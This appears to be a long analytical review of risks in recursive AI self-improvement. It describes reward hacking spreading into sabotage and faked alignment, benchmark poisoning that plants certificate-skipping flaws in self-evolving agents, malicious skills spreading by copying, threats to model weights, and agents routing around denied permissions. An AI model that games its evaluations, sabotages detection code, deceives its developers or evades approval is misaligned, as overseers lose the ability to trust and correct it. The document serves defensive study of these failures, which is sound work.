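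The more candidates a self-improvement loop tries, the more likely it is to select one that exploits a flaw in the evaluation. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw and gets full marks. A loop that tries 1,000 candidates has a 63 per cent chance ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$) of producing at least one such candidate, and it will probably keep it because one that doesn't exploit the flaw can at best equal its score. A random edit that happens to disable the measurement will win just as easily as a deliberate exploit, and so will a candidate that benefits from a flaw an outsider planted by poisoning the benchmark.

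Developers can repair flaws as they find them. Pu and colleagues describe a method, Recursive Reward Improvement, that uses known exploits to correct the scoring rules and to improve how the system generates later tasks and rewards. The method works only on exploits that someone has already noticed.

### Evaluators that change with the system

When a model grades its own work, the updater and the evaluator can fail together. *PACE* (2026) cites earlier findings that such a loop depends on the model being better at checking answers than at producing them, and that this advantage eventually runs out. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that an agent may also learn to satisfy a judge's biases instead of the real objective. Meta's self-rewarding model became a better grader as it trained, so decline is not inevitable, but that experiment covered only a few rounds.

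*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested what happens when a model repeatedly trains on code it has written and approved. The study used four open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. Some filters applied outside rules, such as requiring that the code compile, and others used the model's own judgement.

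A short calculation shows how self-review can become useless. Let $p(c)$ be the probability that the model writes program $c$, and $r(c)$ the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The next model then learns from the distribution

$$q(c) = \frac{p(c)\,r(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\,r(c')}$$

If the reviewer is equally likely to accept anything the model writes, $r$ cancels and $q(c) = p(c)$. Training then proceeds exactly as it would without a reviewer, even if the reviewer rejects three quarters of the programs.

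The table shows the results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of programming problems with tests for correctness. All figures are percentages.

| Filter | Accepted code that runs, round 5 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any self-training | – | 37.2 | 58.2 |
| None | 33.4 | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| Code must compile | 89.8 | 9.8 | 12.7 |
| Model rates its own code | 32.0 | 12.2 | 7.1 |

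With the compile filter, the model produced code that runs, which is close to what the filter measures, but it still lost most of its ability to solve problems. With self-review, the share of working code was about the same as with no filter. Yet self-review led to the best final HumanEval+ score for this model and for two of the other three. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the outside checks they tried were weak and did not consistently beat self-review.

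Pu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that acceptance scores can rise while correctness falls. The clearest figures come from a filter that keeps the code most predictable to the model itself. With SantaCoder, the smallest model, the share of code that passed this filter rose from 16.7 to 23.5 per cent between the first and fifth rounds, while the MBPP+ score fell from 14.3 to 3.2 per cent. HumanEval+ fell only from 7.9 to 6.1 per cent, or three problems out of 164. The pass rate also rose for two other models and stayed level for the fourth. The pass rate is a weak measure of leniency, however, because the filter was set to keep a quarter of the candidates. All the models also declined without any reviewer, so the experiment is stronger evidence that self-review failed to stop the decline than that it caused it.

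Comparing versions is even harder when the grading standard changes between them. Suppose the old version scored 60 under last month's standard and the new one scores 70 under this month's. If the old version scores 72 when regraded under the new standard, the apparent gain of 10 points is actually a loss of 2. Pu and colleagues report that graders can become more lenient without any gain in capability, and recommend rescoring earlier versions under the new standard. They add that the new standard also needs checking, because comparable scores can still measure the wrong thing.

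### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

A hack can also change the system that learns it. Researchers at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on coding exercises, then trained it by reinforcement learning on exercises from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating.

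The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals, and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. This is the most worrying result for recursive self-improvement, because one flawed test could lead to a series of them if a laboratory used such a model to build its next evaluator.

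Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. A test that resembled the safety training would therefore have missed the problem. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. This suggests that the misconduct spreads because the model learns to treat cheating as part of a generally bad character, and that it can learn to cheat without making that association. Because the model still cheats, its score remains as misleading as before.

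The researchers supplied the knowledge of the cheats and chose exercises they knew were vulnerable, so the experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen, but not how often. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that reward hacking can spread to other misconduct as a reason to test accepted updates independently. The sabotage result supports them, because the score used to accept an update cannot reveal such a change.

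### When outside evaluators face the same problem

Independent evaluators also have to decide how to score cheating by a model. METR's time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating.

The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change the estimate of a model's time horizon if the model cheats on many of the longest tasks. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator drops those four attempts and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Depending on the scoring, the same task therefore lies beyond the time horizon, exactly on it or well within it.

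None of these rules is right in general. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have done the work but took a shortcut. Dropping the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get a high score, which is useful to know but differs from the ability to do the work. For a developer who wants to know whether AI can take over a research task, the lowest figure is probably the safest guide, because a faked result is useless for the next stage of the work. Even that figure may be too high, since all three rules count undetected cheating as success.

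## How a self-improving system can be attacked

An attacker can design a test that gives a self-improving system the same flaw a badly designed test could cause by accident. Deliberate flaws are harder to guard against because an attacker can search for ones that the developer's checks will miss. Attackers also gain more from a self-improving system than from an ordinary one, because a flaw they plant in one version may pass to every later version.

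A threat model states who could cause harm, by what route and with what access. Four kinds of attacker matter most for RSI.

| Attacker | Access | What could reach later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier | Offers data, tools or benchmarks, but cannot touch the system | A flaw that the system learns from this material |
| Insider | Works with the code, data or models | A flaw planted directly, or a hidden loyalty to the insider |
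| Thief of model weights | Holds a copy of the trained parameters | Nothing in the original, but the thief can build successors to the copy |
| Someone who takes over a research agent | Can do whatever the agent may do | Altered training data, code or tests |

### Stealing models and methods

A model's weights are a set of files, so a developer can keep them on a few well-guarded servers. If someone steals them, the developer cannot recall the copy or control what the thief trains it to do. A stolen model that can do AI research is worth more than one that can only answer questions, because it can help the thief build the next model. The thief still needs chips to supply the computing power.

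Methods for improving AI are harder to guard than model weights. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how attackers might obtain these techniques and know-how. Staff remember them and share them in code, documents and messages, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, an attacker whose methods are two years out of date could get about $2^{24/8} = 8$ times as much from the same chips by stealing current methods.

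Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes of attack and sort attackers into five levels of capability. The experts they consulted rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in the defender's staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level. Better computer security alone would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

The report matches the five levels of attacker with five levels of protection. The first two levels of protection are mostly good corporate practice. The third adds formal classification of secrets, programmes against insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers. The top two could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and some of these measures may be impossible without government help. The main principle is compartmentalisation, so that few people or machines hold a complete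 method. For model weights, IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, recommends that American defence and intelligence bodies agree on security guidelines and try them out in a government facility.

### Research agents as insiders

Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems doing research inside laboratories have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one of these systems could subtly influence how future AI systems develop. The systems need much of this access because they cannot improve training code that they are not allowed to read or edit.

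Research agents may also read a lot of outside material, such as software libraries, papers and benchmarks. An attacker who controls some of that material might get an agent to misuse its permissions without entering the company's network. The outside supplier in the table would then be able to do what an insider can.

Some protections against human insiders do not work on AI agents. A laboratory cannot check an agent's past employers or deter it with the threat of prison. It may run thousands of copies of one model, and an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead others. Compartmentalisation also sacrifices more if the agent is useful because it can combine work from several projects. But a laboratory can record everything an agent does, limit its permissions to one task and restart it from a known state, none of which is practical with employees.

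IAPS's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a think-tank report, describes similar harms that could occur without an attacker. A model that had learned harmful behaviour might leak its own code or corrupt the development of its successors. The report recommends learning from the strict security of nuclear and biological research. A developer who finds a corrupted successor may not know at first whether an attacker was involved, so the same controls have to cover both cases.

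The best experimental evidence on how an outsider could corrupt a self-improving system's successors comes from small research agents, and the underlying idea is forty years old.

### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described an attack that made two changes to a compiler, a program that turns the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. Compilers are programs too, so programmers use an existing compiler to build the next one.

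1. When the compiler processes a chosen program, such as the one that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret way in.
2. When it processes the source code of a compiler, it adds both changes to the result.

The attacker can then restore the compiler's original source code. Anyone who inspects the source finds nothing wrong, but compiling it with the compromised compiler reproduces the attack in the new one. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

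In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno (2026) asked whether something similar could happen to an AI agent that writes its own next version. They tested three systems from the opening section, all initially uncompromised: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents. The attacker in their threat model cannot change the agent or its model and controls only the benchmark, for instance by publishing one or by circulating an altered copy of a well-known one.

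### What the poisoned benchmark did

The main experiment concerned programs that fetch data from websites. A website proves its identity with a certificate. A program that skips the certificate check still works, but it also accepts an impostor, who can read or alter the data on the way.

Roesner and Kohno wrote two sets of five programming tasks. In the poisoned set, the test servers had certificates that a normal check rejects, so a program could pass only by skipping the check. Programmers sometimes do this legitimately on private test servers, which makes the tasks look harmless. The clean set was the same except that the certificates were valid.

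The agents improved themselves on one of the two sets for 4 to 12 generations. Each resulting agent then solved ten new tasks three times each. These tasks involved ordinary public websites and gave no reason to skip the check. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions skipped the check after the agent had evolved on the poisoned set.

| Scaffold | Model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
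| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | – |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 30 |

In all eight runs on the clean set, the number was 0.

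The flaw also appeared in programs where fetching data was a minor step, such as those that install a software package or look up a user's picture. Between 10 and all 15 of the 15 solutions skipped the check, depending on the agent and on whether the task mentioned a secure connection. These solutions did their job, so they would have passed a test of whether the program works.

### Model and scaffold both mattered

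Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the flaw in none of its solutions in the Darwin Gödel Machine but in all of them in the other two systems, so its results in the first gave no assurance about the others. The scaffold did not determine the outcome by itself either, because Qwen3.5-397B produced the flaw every time in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A developer who approved the model and the scaffold separately could miss a danger that arises only when they are combined.

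Judging from the logs, the scaffold seems to have made a difference by determining what the agent changed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent wrote a code-generating tool and later had to choose whether to use it. Gpt-oss-120b built an unsafe tool in one run but never used it. Sonnet built one tool that looked for trusted certificates and another that skipped the certificate check only on request. The other two systems changed the instructions the agent reads while working. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, Sonnet's instruction was to include a way to switch off the check "when needed", and Sonnet then switched it off in every held-out solution.

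The Darwin Gödel Machine results need a large qualification because Roesner and Kohno altered the system's prompt. The original prompt tells the system to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks. In early trials, the system never produced the kind of tool the attack needs, so they removed this advice and encouraged reusable code instead. A real attacker who controlled only the benchmark could not have changed the prompt. Qwen's 30 out of 30 is therefore not a successful attack on the published system. Sonnet's zeros are more impressive because it resisted even after the change made the system easier to attack.

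The number of runs is also small. All 30 solutions in a run come from one evolved agent, so for most purposes they count as one observation. Sonnet had five poisoned runs, and the attack succeeded in the three outside the Darwin Gödel Machine. If the scaffold made no difference, the three successes would still fall in exactly those runs one time in ten. The evidence that the poison caused the flaw is much stronger. Three pairings of scaffold and model had two poisoned and two clean runs each, and in every pairing the flaw appeared in both poisoned runs and neither clean run. By chance, one pairing would split that way one time in six, and all three one time in 216. Roesner and Kohno also found the tool or instruction responsible in each case.

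The certificate flaw was chosen from five candidates because it did best in early trials, so its success rate is not typical. Most attempts to make the agents add a backdoor failed. The backdoor appeared in 12 of 30 solutions in one run of the altered Darwin Gödel Machine and did not carry over in the other systems. Two further flaws, chosen using lessons from the first experiment, did better. One made programs accept data without checking the signature that proves it genuine. This flaw appeared in 43 of 48 held-out solutions in the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 in Hyperagents and 15 in the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

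Every task in the poisoned sets encouraged the same flaw, whereas a real attacker might have to hide a few bad tasks in a large benchmark. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether this would work. If 5 tasks out of 500 reward the flaw, it adds at most one percentage point to the score. The formula in the previous section gives a random error of about 2.2 points on such a benchmark when the agent passes half the tasks, so selection would favour the flaw only weakly. But selection would not remove it either, and a system that plans its next change from the log of a single failed task could still pick a poisoned one by chance.

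### Clean benchmarks did not remove the flaw

Thompson's attack survives when programmers rebuild the compiler from clean source code. Roesner and Kohno tested for similar persistence by taking one contaminated agent from each system and letting it continue to improve itself on different benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 held-out solutions still had the flaw.

| Later benchmark | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
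|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security, with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark failed to remove the flaw because a program that skips the check still works when the certificate is valid, so removing the flaw didn't improve the score. Thompson's compiler puts its attack back each time, whereas these agents kept the flaw only because nothing in the score favoured removing it. This is encouraging, because it means the right test can remove the flaw.

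Finding the right test is harder. The general security benchmark included a task on certificates, but its wording did not mention secure connections. The agents passed it about half the time because it did not trigger their unsafe habit. Only a benchmark the researchers designed with knowledge of the attack made much difference. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. The Self-Improving Coding Agent narrowed its instruction to cases that call for it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a second, safe tool but kept the unsafe one and sometimes used it.

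### Planted skills that spread by copying

An outside supplier can also attack through the shared skill library. An agent that writes a new skill often looks up similar ones first, and it may copy harmful code from them. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this self-poisoning in *EVOMAL*. It can happen even if the agent only reads the attacker's skill and never runs it.

Wu and colleagues added eight malicious skills to a library of 232 harmless ones, disguising them as ordinary utilities and writing them to encourage copying. Six models then worked through 153 software tasks and wrote a tool for each. They copied the malicious pattern into a new skill in 20.3 to 41.8 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. These rates were 18 to 32 percentage points higher than when the planted skills contained nothing harmful. By the end, the libraries held five to nine times as many malicious skills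 as the attacker had planted, and nearly all the copies worked. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, copied the harmful code in 11.1 per cent of tasks even when nothing in the planted skills encouraged copying.

The test most relevant to RSI ran over several rounds. After each round, the researchers replaced half of the library with skills the agent had just written, and after the first they also removed everything the attacker had planted. In the fifth round, Qwen3-Coder-Next still wrote malicious skills in 68 per cent of tasks, because it was copying its own earlier ones. The infection also persisted in two of the other models, disappeared at once in two more, and slowly declined in the last.

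Wu and colleagues explain the differences with a formula like the one that epidemiologists use for infections. On average, each infected skill leads to

$$\rho = c\,q\,\phi$$

infected skills in the next round. Here $q$ is how often agents look the skill up in a round, $c$ is the chance that they copy the harmful part when they do, and $\phi$ is the share of new skills that survives the next replacement. The infection tends to grow if $\rho$ is above one and to die out if it is below. If $c$ is 0.6 and $\phi$ is 0.5, for example, an infected skill has to turn up more than 3.3 times per round to keep the infection going.

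This explains why DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which copied most readily, did not stay infected. Its skills were so specific that later tasks never retrieved them, while Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote general ones that they kept retrieving. Reusable skills normally make a skill library more useful, but they also help an infection last. However, with the values Wu and colleagues had measured, the formula wrongly predicted that DeepSeek's infection would grow. They think its copies crowded each other out of the search results.

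The headline rates are higher than a typical user should expect. Wu and colleagues selected the 153 tasks from a set of 500 because they suited tool-writing, and they asked the agent for a new tool every time. DeepSeek's rate was 41.8 per cent on those tasks but 25.8 per cent on all 500. The planted skills made up about one in 30 entries, whereas an audit that the paper cites found 157 malicious skills among 98,380 in public marketplaces, or about one in 630. Even so, a single planted skill that suited the tasks led DeepSeek to write malicious ones in 19.6 per cent of them. The experiments ran in a sandbox with fake credentials, so they show how agents copy code but don't test what an attacker could achieve against a company's other defences.

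### Provenance

One defence is to record where every benchmark, dataset and skill came from and which versions of the system used it. Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered the material since a trusted person approved it, but not that it was harmless at the time.

Self-improvement also makes defence harder because the harmful skill may come from the developer's own agent. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a list of forbidden names caught none of the skills that agents had written. A standard code scanner caught 85 per cent, but only 7 per cent after a small change to the harmful code. A classifier for malicious instructions caught 11 per cent and wrongly flagged 43 per cent of the agents' clean skills. Wu and colleagues also prove that once the agent has read a planted skill, a defence cannot reduce copying if it checks only the skills outsiders submit and which of those the agent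 runs.

They therefore propose quarantining agent-written skills until a curator has reviewed and signed them. An infection could then start but not spread, provided that the curator recognises the harmful code. However, the agent cannot build on its own work until the review is finished. If it writes a skill for every task and the curators cannot keep up, the improvement loop slows to their pace.

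A simpler measure was to add four lines to the agent's standing instructions, warning it about the kind of text that the planted skills used. This cut the rate to at most 1.8 per cent in the main tests. General advice to be careful left DeepSeek's rate above 30 per cent, so whoever writes the warning needs to know the trick. The specific warning also worked against several disguised versions of the attack, but Wu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who had read its exact wording and designed around it.

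### Independent tests

A developer can also test each new version on tasks that the benchmark's supplier never saw. Roesner and Kohno suggest that a self-improving system should always have an internal benchmark for properties it must keep, such as security, regardless of what an outside benchmark rewards. The grader has to check how the program works as well as whether it works, because the flawed programs passed ordinary tests.

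Such an inspection needs few samples if the inspector knows what to look for. In the weakest result, the signature flaw appeared in 15 of 48 solutions, or 31 per cent. If solutions were independent, the probability that at least one of eight contained the flaw would be $1 - 0.69^8$, or about 95 per cent. No comparable calculation is possible for an unknown flaw or one that appears only in rare circumstances.

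Independent reviewers matter as much as independent tasks. The Self-Improving Coding Agent has a committee of three AI reviewers that examines every proposed change. In the runs with Qwen, all three endorsed skipping the certificate check because it raised the score. In the run with Sonnet, the agent that proposed the changes called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and suggested a correction. The committee asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed in place.

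Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer and instructed it to veto anything insecure. In the first generation, it approved the unsafe instruction, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and half the held-out solutions had the flaw. In the next generation, it rejected the unsafe version, and all the solutions were safe. This was one experiment with one model, but it supports their suggestion that a security veto should ignore benchmark scores.

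### Rollback

A developer who finds a flaw can return to a version from before the attack, but the attack may have come early. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent with Qwen, the unsafe instruction appeared in the first generation of one run and the second generation of the other. A developer who noticed it later would have to give up nearly all the improvement or try to separate the good changes from the bad.

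The surviving infections in the skill libraries show that deleting the original source of the flaw is not enough. The developer also has to trace everything that inherited the flaw, which is possible only with good records of provenance. Pu and colleagues add that developers must reassess their protections whenever the loop can change its own rules for validation or access. A research agent that can edit the backups could damage the clean version along with the current one, so the backups and the permission to restore them need to be out of its reach.

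Rollback also does not fix what the agents have already produced. Roesner and Kohno note that if anyone had used contaminated agents to write software for real use, they would have had to consider notifying everyone responsible for the affected systems. At a laboratory whose agents write most of its code, those systems could include the software that trains, tests and monitors its next model.

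## Who checks the work when AI systems build AI systems

Most defences against a corrupted update depend at some point on a person to sign the new skill, read the flagged change or decide which version to restore. A laboratory that runs more agents has more changes to check, but its reviewers have no more time to check them.

### Ten reviewers and a thousand changes

Suppose a laboratory has ten reviewers, each of whom can properly check 20 changes a day. Its agents propose 1,000 changes a day, 50 of which contain a serious fault. The reviewers can check a fifth of the changes properly and let the rest through unchecked, or they can spend a fifth of the usual time on every change. If they hold the unchecked changes for later instead, the queue grows by 800 a day.

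Suppose also that a full review finds 80 per cent of faults. If the reviewers pick 200 changes at random, these contain ten of the 50 faults on average, and the reviewers find eight. If they read everything quickly instead, the number they find depends on how people spot faults. If a reviewer is equally likely to spot a fault in any minute of reading, a full review misses it with probability 0.2, and a review a fifth as long misses it with probability $0.2^{1/5} \approx 0.72$. The reviewers then find about 14 of the 50. But if they need most of the usual time to understand a change, quick reading may find almost nothing, and they would do better to sample.

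Reviewers could also start with the changes that look riskiest. If 40 of the 50 faults are in the top 200, the reviewers find 32. This is much better, but at 1,000 changes a day another AI system will probably do the sorting. A fault that looks harmless, like the skipped certificate check in the poisoned benchmark, would also be among the changes nobody reads.

### What happened at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes each engineer merged, using AI tools with no spending limit. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its goal after ten months, and by then it labelled about 90 per cent of changes as written by AI.

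The volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times its level then, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The table shows how review shifted, as a percentage of all proposed changes.

| Type of review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89 | 68 |
| Review with a comment written by a person | 39 | 21 |
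| Automated review | 19 | 84 |

Reviewers left written comments on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, since the volume had tripled and 21 per cent of it received a comment. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 per cent of the old volume to 32 per cent of the new. The company measured success by merged changes per engineer, which captured neither increase.

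The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, such as a skipped security check. The study also covers only one company, although its unlimited AI budgets and strong push for speed probably make it more like an AI laboratory than most firms are.

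Less detailed evidence from elsewhere supports the same conclusion. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. People who do review AI-written code may put more effort into it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI reviewers did not report less difficulty keeping up. This does not show that AI review is useless, because teams that were already struggling may have been the most likely to adopt it. At least one company, StrongDM, has a rule in its instructions to its agents that people must not review the code.

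AI laboratories face the same pressure. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour workday of human labour. Before June, its agents' total running time was below the total hours worked by humans. Running time is a poor guide to output, because an agent may write in an hour what takes a person a day, or spend that hour making no progress.

Even so, the ratio limits how much checking is possible. If a person needs a tenth of a workday to check one agent-workday, checking takes 31 per cent of all human labour. If it takes a third of a workday, nobody has time for anything else. As the ratio rises, people have to move from approving each decision ("in the loop") to watching for exceptions ("on the loop") or setting objectives and reviewing overall results ("over the loop"), in the terms used by *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic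 AI* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

### When approval stops being control

Even reviewers who have enough time may defer to a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. People with this bias follow bad advice and overlook problems that the machine did not flag. In a 1999 experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Deference can also fade. Judges in Kentucky adjusted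 their decisions to a risk-scoring tool but later drifted back to their earlier habits. Judges can draw on experience to disagree with a tool, but someone reviewing a new training method invented by an AI system may have no earlier practice to return to. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) worries that people will let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe.

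Repeated requests for confirmation cause a different problem, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls approval fatigue. People start to approve the requests without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. These reports cannot show how often approval prevents damage, but they do show that damage can occur even when there is an approval step.

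A little probability makes this more precise. Let $f$ be the share of proposed changes that are faulty, $a_F$ the share of faulty changes that a reviewer approves and $a_S$ the share of sound ones. The chance that an approved change is faulty is

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{f\,a_F}{f\,a_F + (1-f)\,a_S}$$

Suppose 5 per cent of proposed changes are faulty ($f = 0.05$) and reviewers approve 98 per cent of sound changes ($a_S = 0.98$). A reviewer who approves only 20 per cent of faulty changes reduces the chance that an approved change is faulty from 5 to 1.1 per cent. One who approves 95 per cent of them reduces it only to 4.9 per cent, which makes the review almost worthless as a check. Both reviewers approve nearly everything, so their approval rates would not reveal how much they differ. A laboratory could measure the difference by including changes with known faults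 and counting how many each reviewer approves.

A long run of approvals is weak evidence that an agent deserves more freedom because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, users may approve actions out of habit, fatigue or deadline pressure instead of trust. The paper also notes that agents try to find another route after a user denies them permission, so even a careful refusal may not stop the action. Records would help people catch these workarounds later, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20 per cent of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

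Better review procedures can make approval more informative. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on an AI system's answer if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations help less reliably. They can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. That condition may not hold in AI research, where checking a result may mean running the experiment again.

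AI reviewers do not get tired, but they make errors of their own. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by language models checking whether other AI systems had followed rules. Elaborate records of how the work was done led some models to reject correct work with confidence, but did not make them miss errors. The evidence of any error was always visible in these tasks, whereas the faults that matter most in a self-improving system may leave no visible evidence.

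### AI systems as safety researchers

If people cannot check everything, perhaps AI systems should do the safety research too. One reason OpenAI gives for building an automated researcher is that the same system could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. OpenAI also says that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it cannot assume safety will keep pace.

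In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel.

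1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results that the other agents have posted, then writes a short paper proposing a training method.
2. A separate copy of Claude reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. An evaluator scores the result and posts it for all five agents to read. The agent then starts again, for up to 48 hours.

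The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

An agent's overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. Shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 give $(0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.1)^{1/3} \approx 0.25$, and a method that fails to improve any one benchmark scores zero. Methods that significantly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions did not count.

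The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was unfair to the humans, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a direct one. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test or revise it. The winning AI method was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated its score.

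A second experiment is more informative about human judgement. It compared 30 runs in which agents started from the human ideas and developed them freely with 30 in which agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. For problems of this sort, a good starting idea from a person seems to add little once an agent can easily test many ideas.

In the version closest to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 examples, it had brought the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. But Sonnet 5 had chosen its data using the same score, measured on the same ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment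 training.

All of these results depend on someone having first built a test for the failure, and a new or rare kind of misconduct has no benchmark for agents to improve on. Some failures may also appear only when a model works for days, so 30-minute experiments would miss them. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive later training on other tasks. Anthropic's own summary fairly calls the results "early positive signals".

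Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that it would score higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method. But Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, reviewed the code and judged suspected cheating. If it has a blind spot, all three roles share it, so the true rate could be higher.

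### Weak models supervising strong ones

An earlier Anthropic experiment addressed a harder problem, which is how people could train a system that is better than they are at the task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how the researchers used a small model as a stand-in for people. The weak model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

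$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 65 has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94), but less well on code (0.47). The second-best method worked on mathematics but worsened the results on code.

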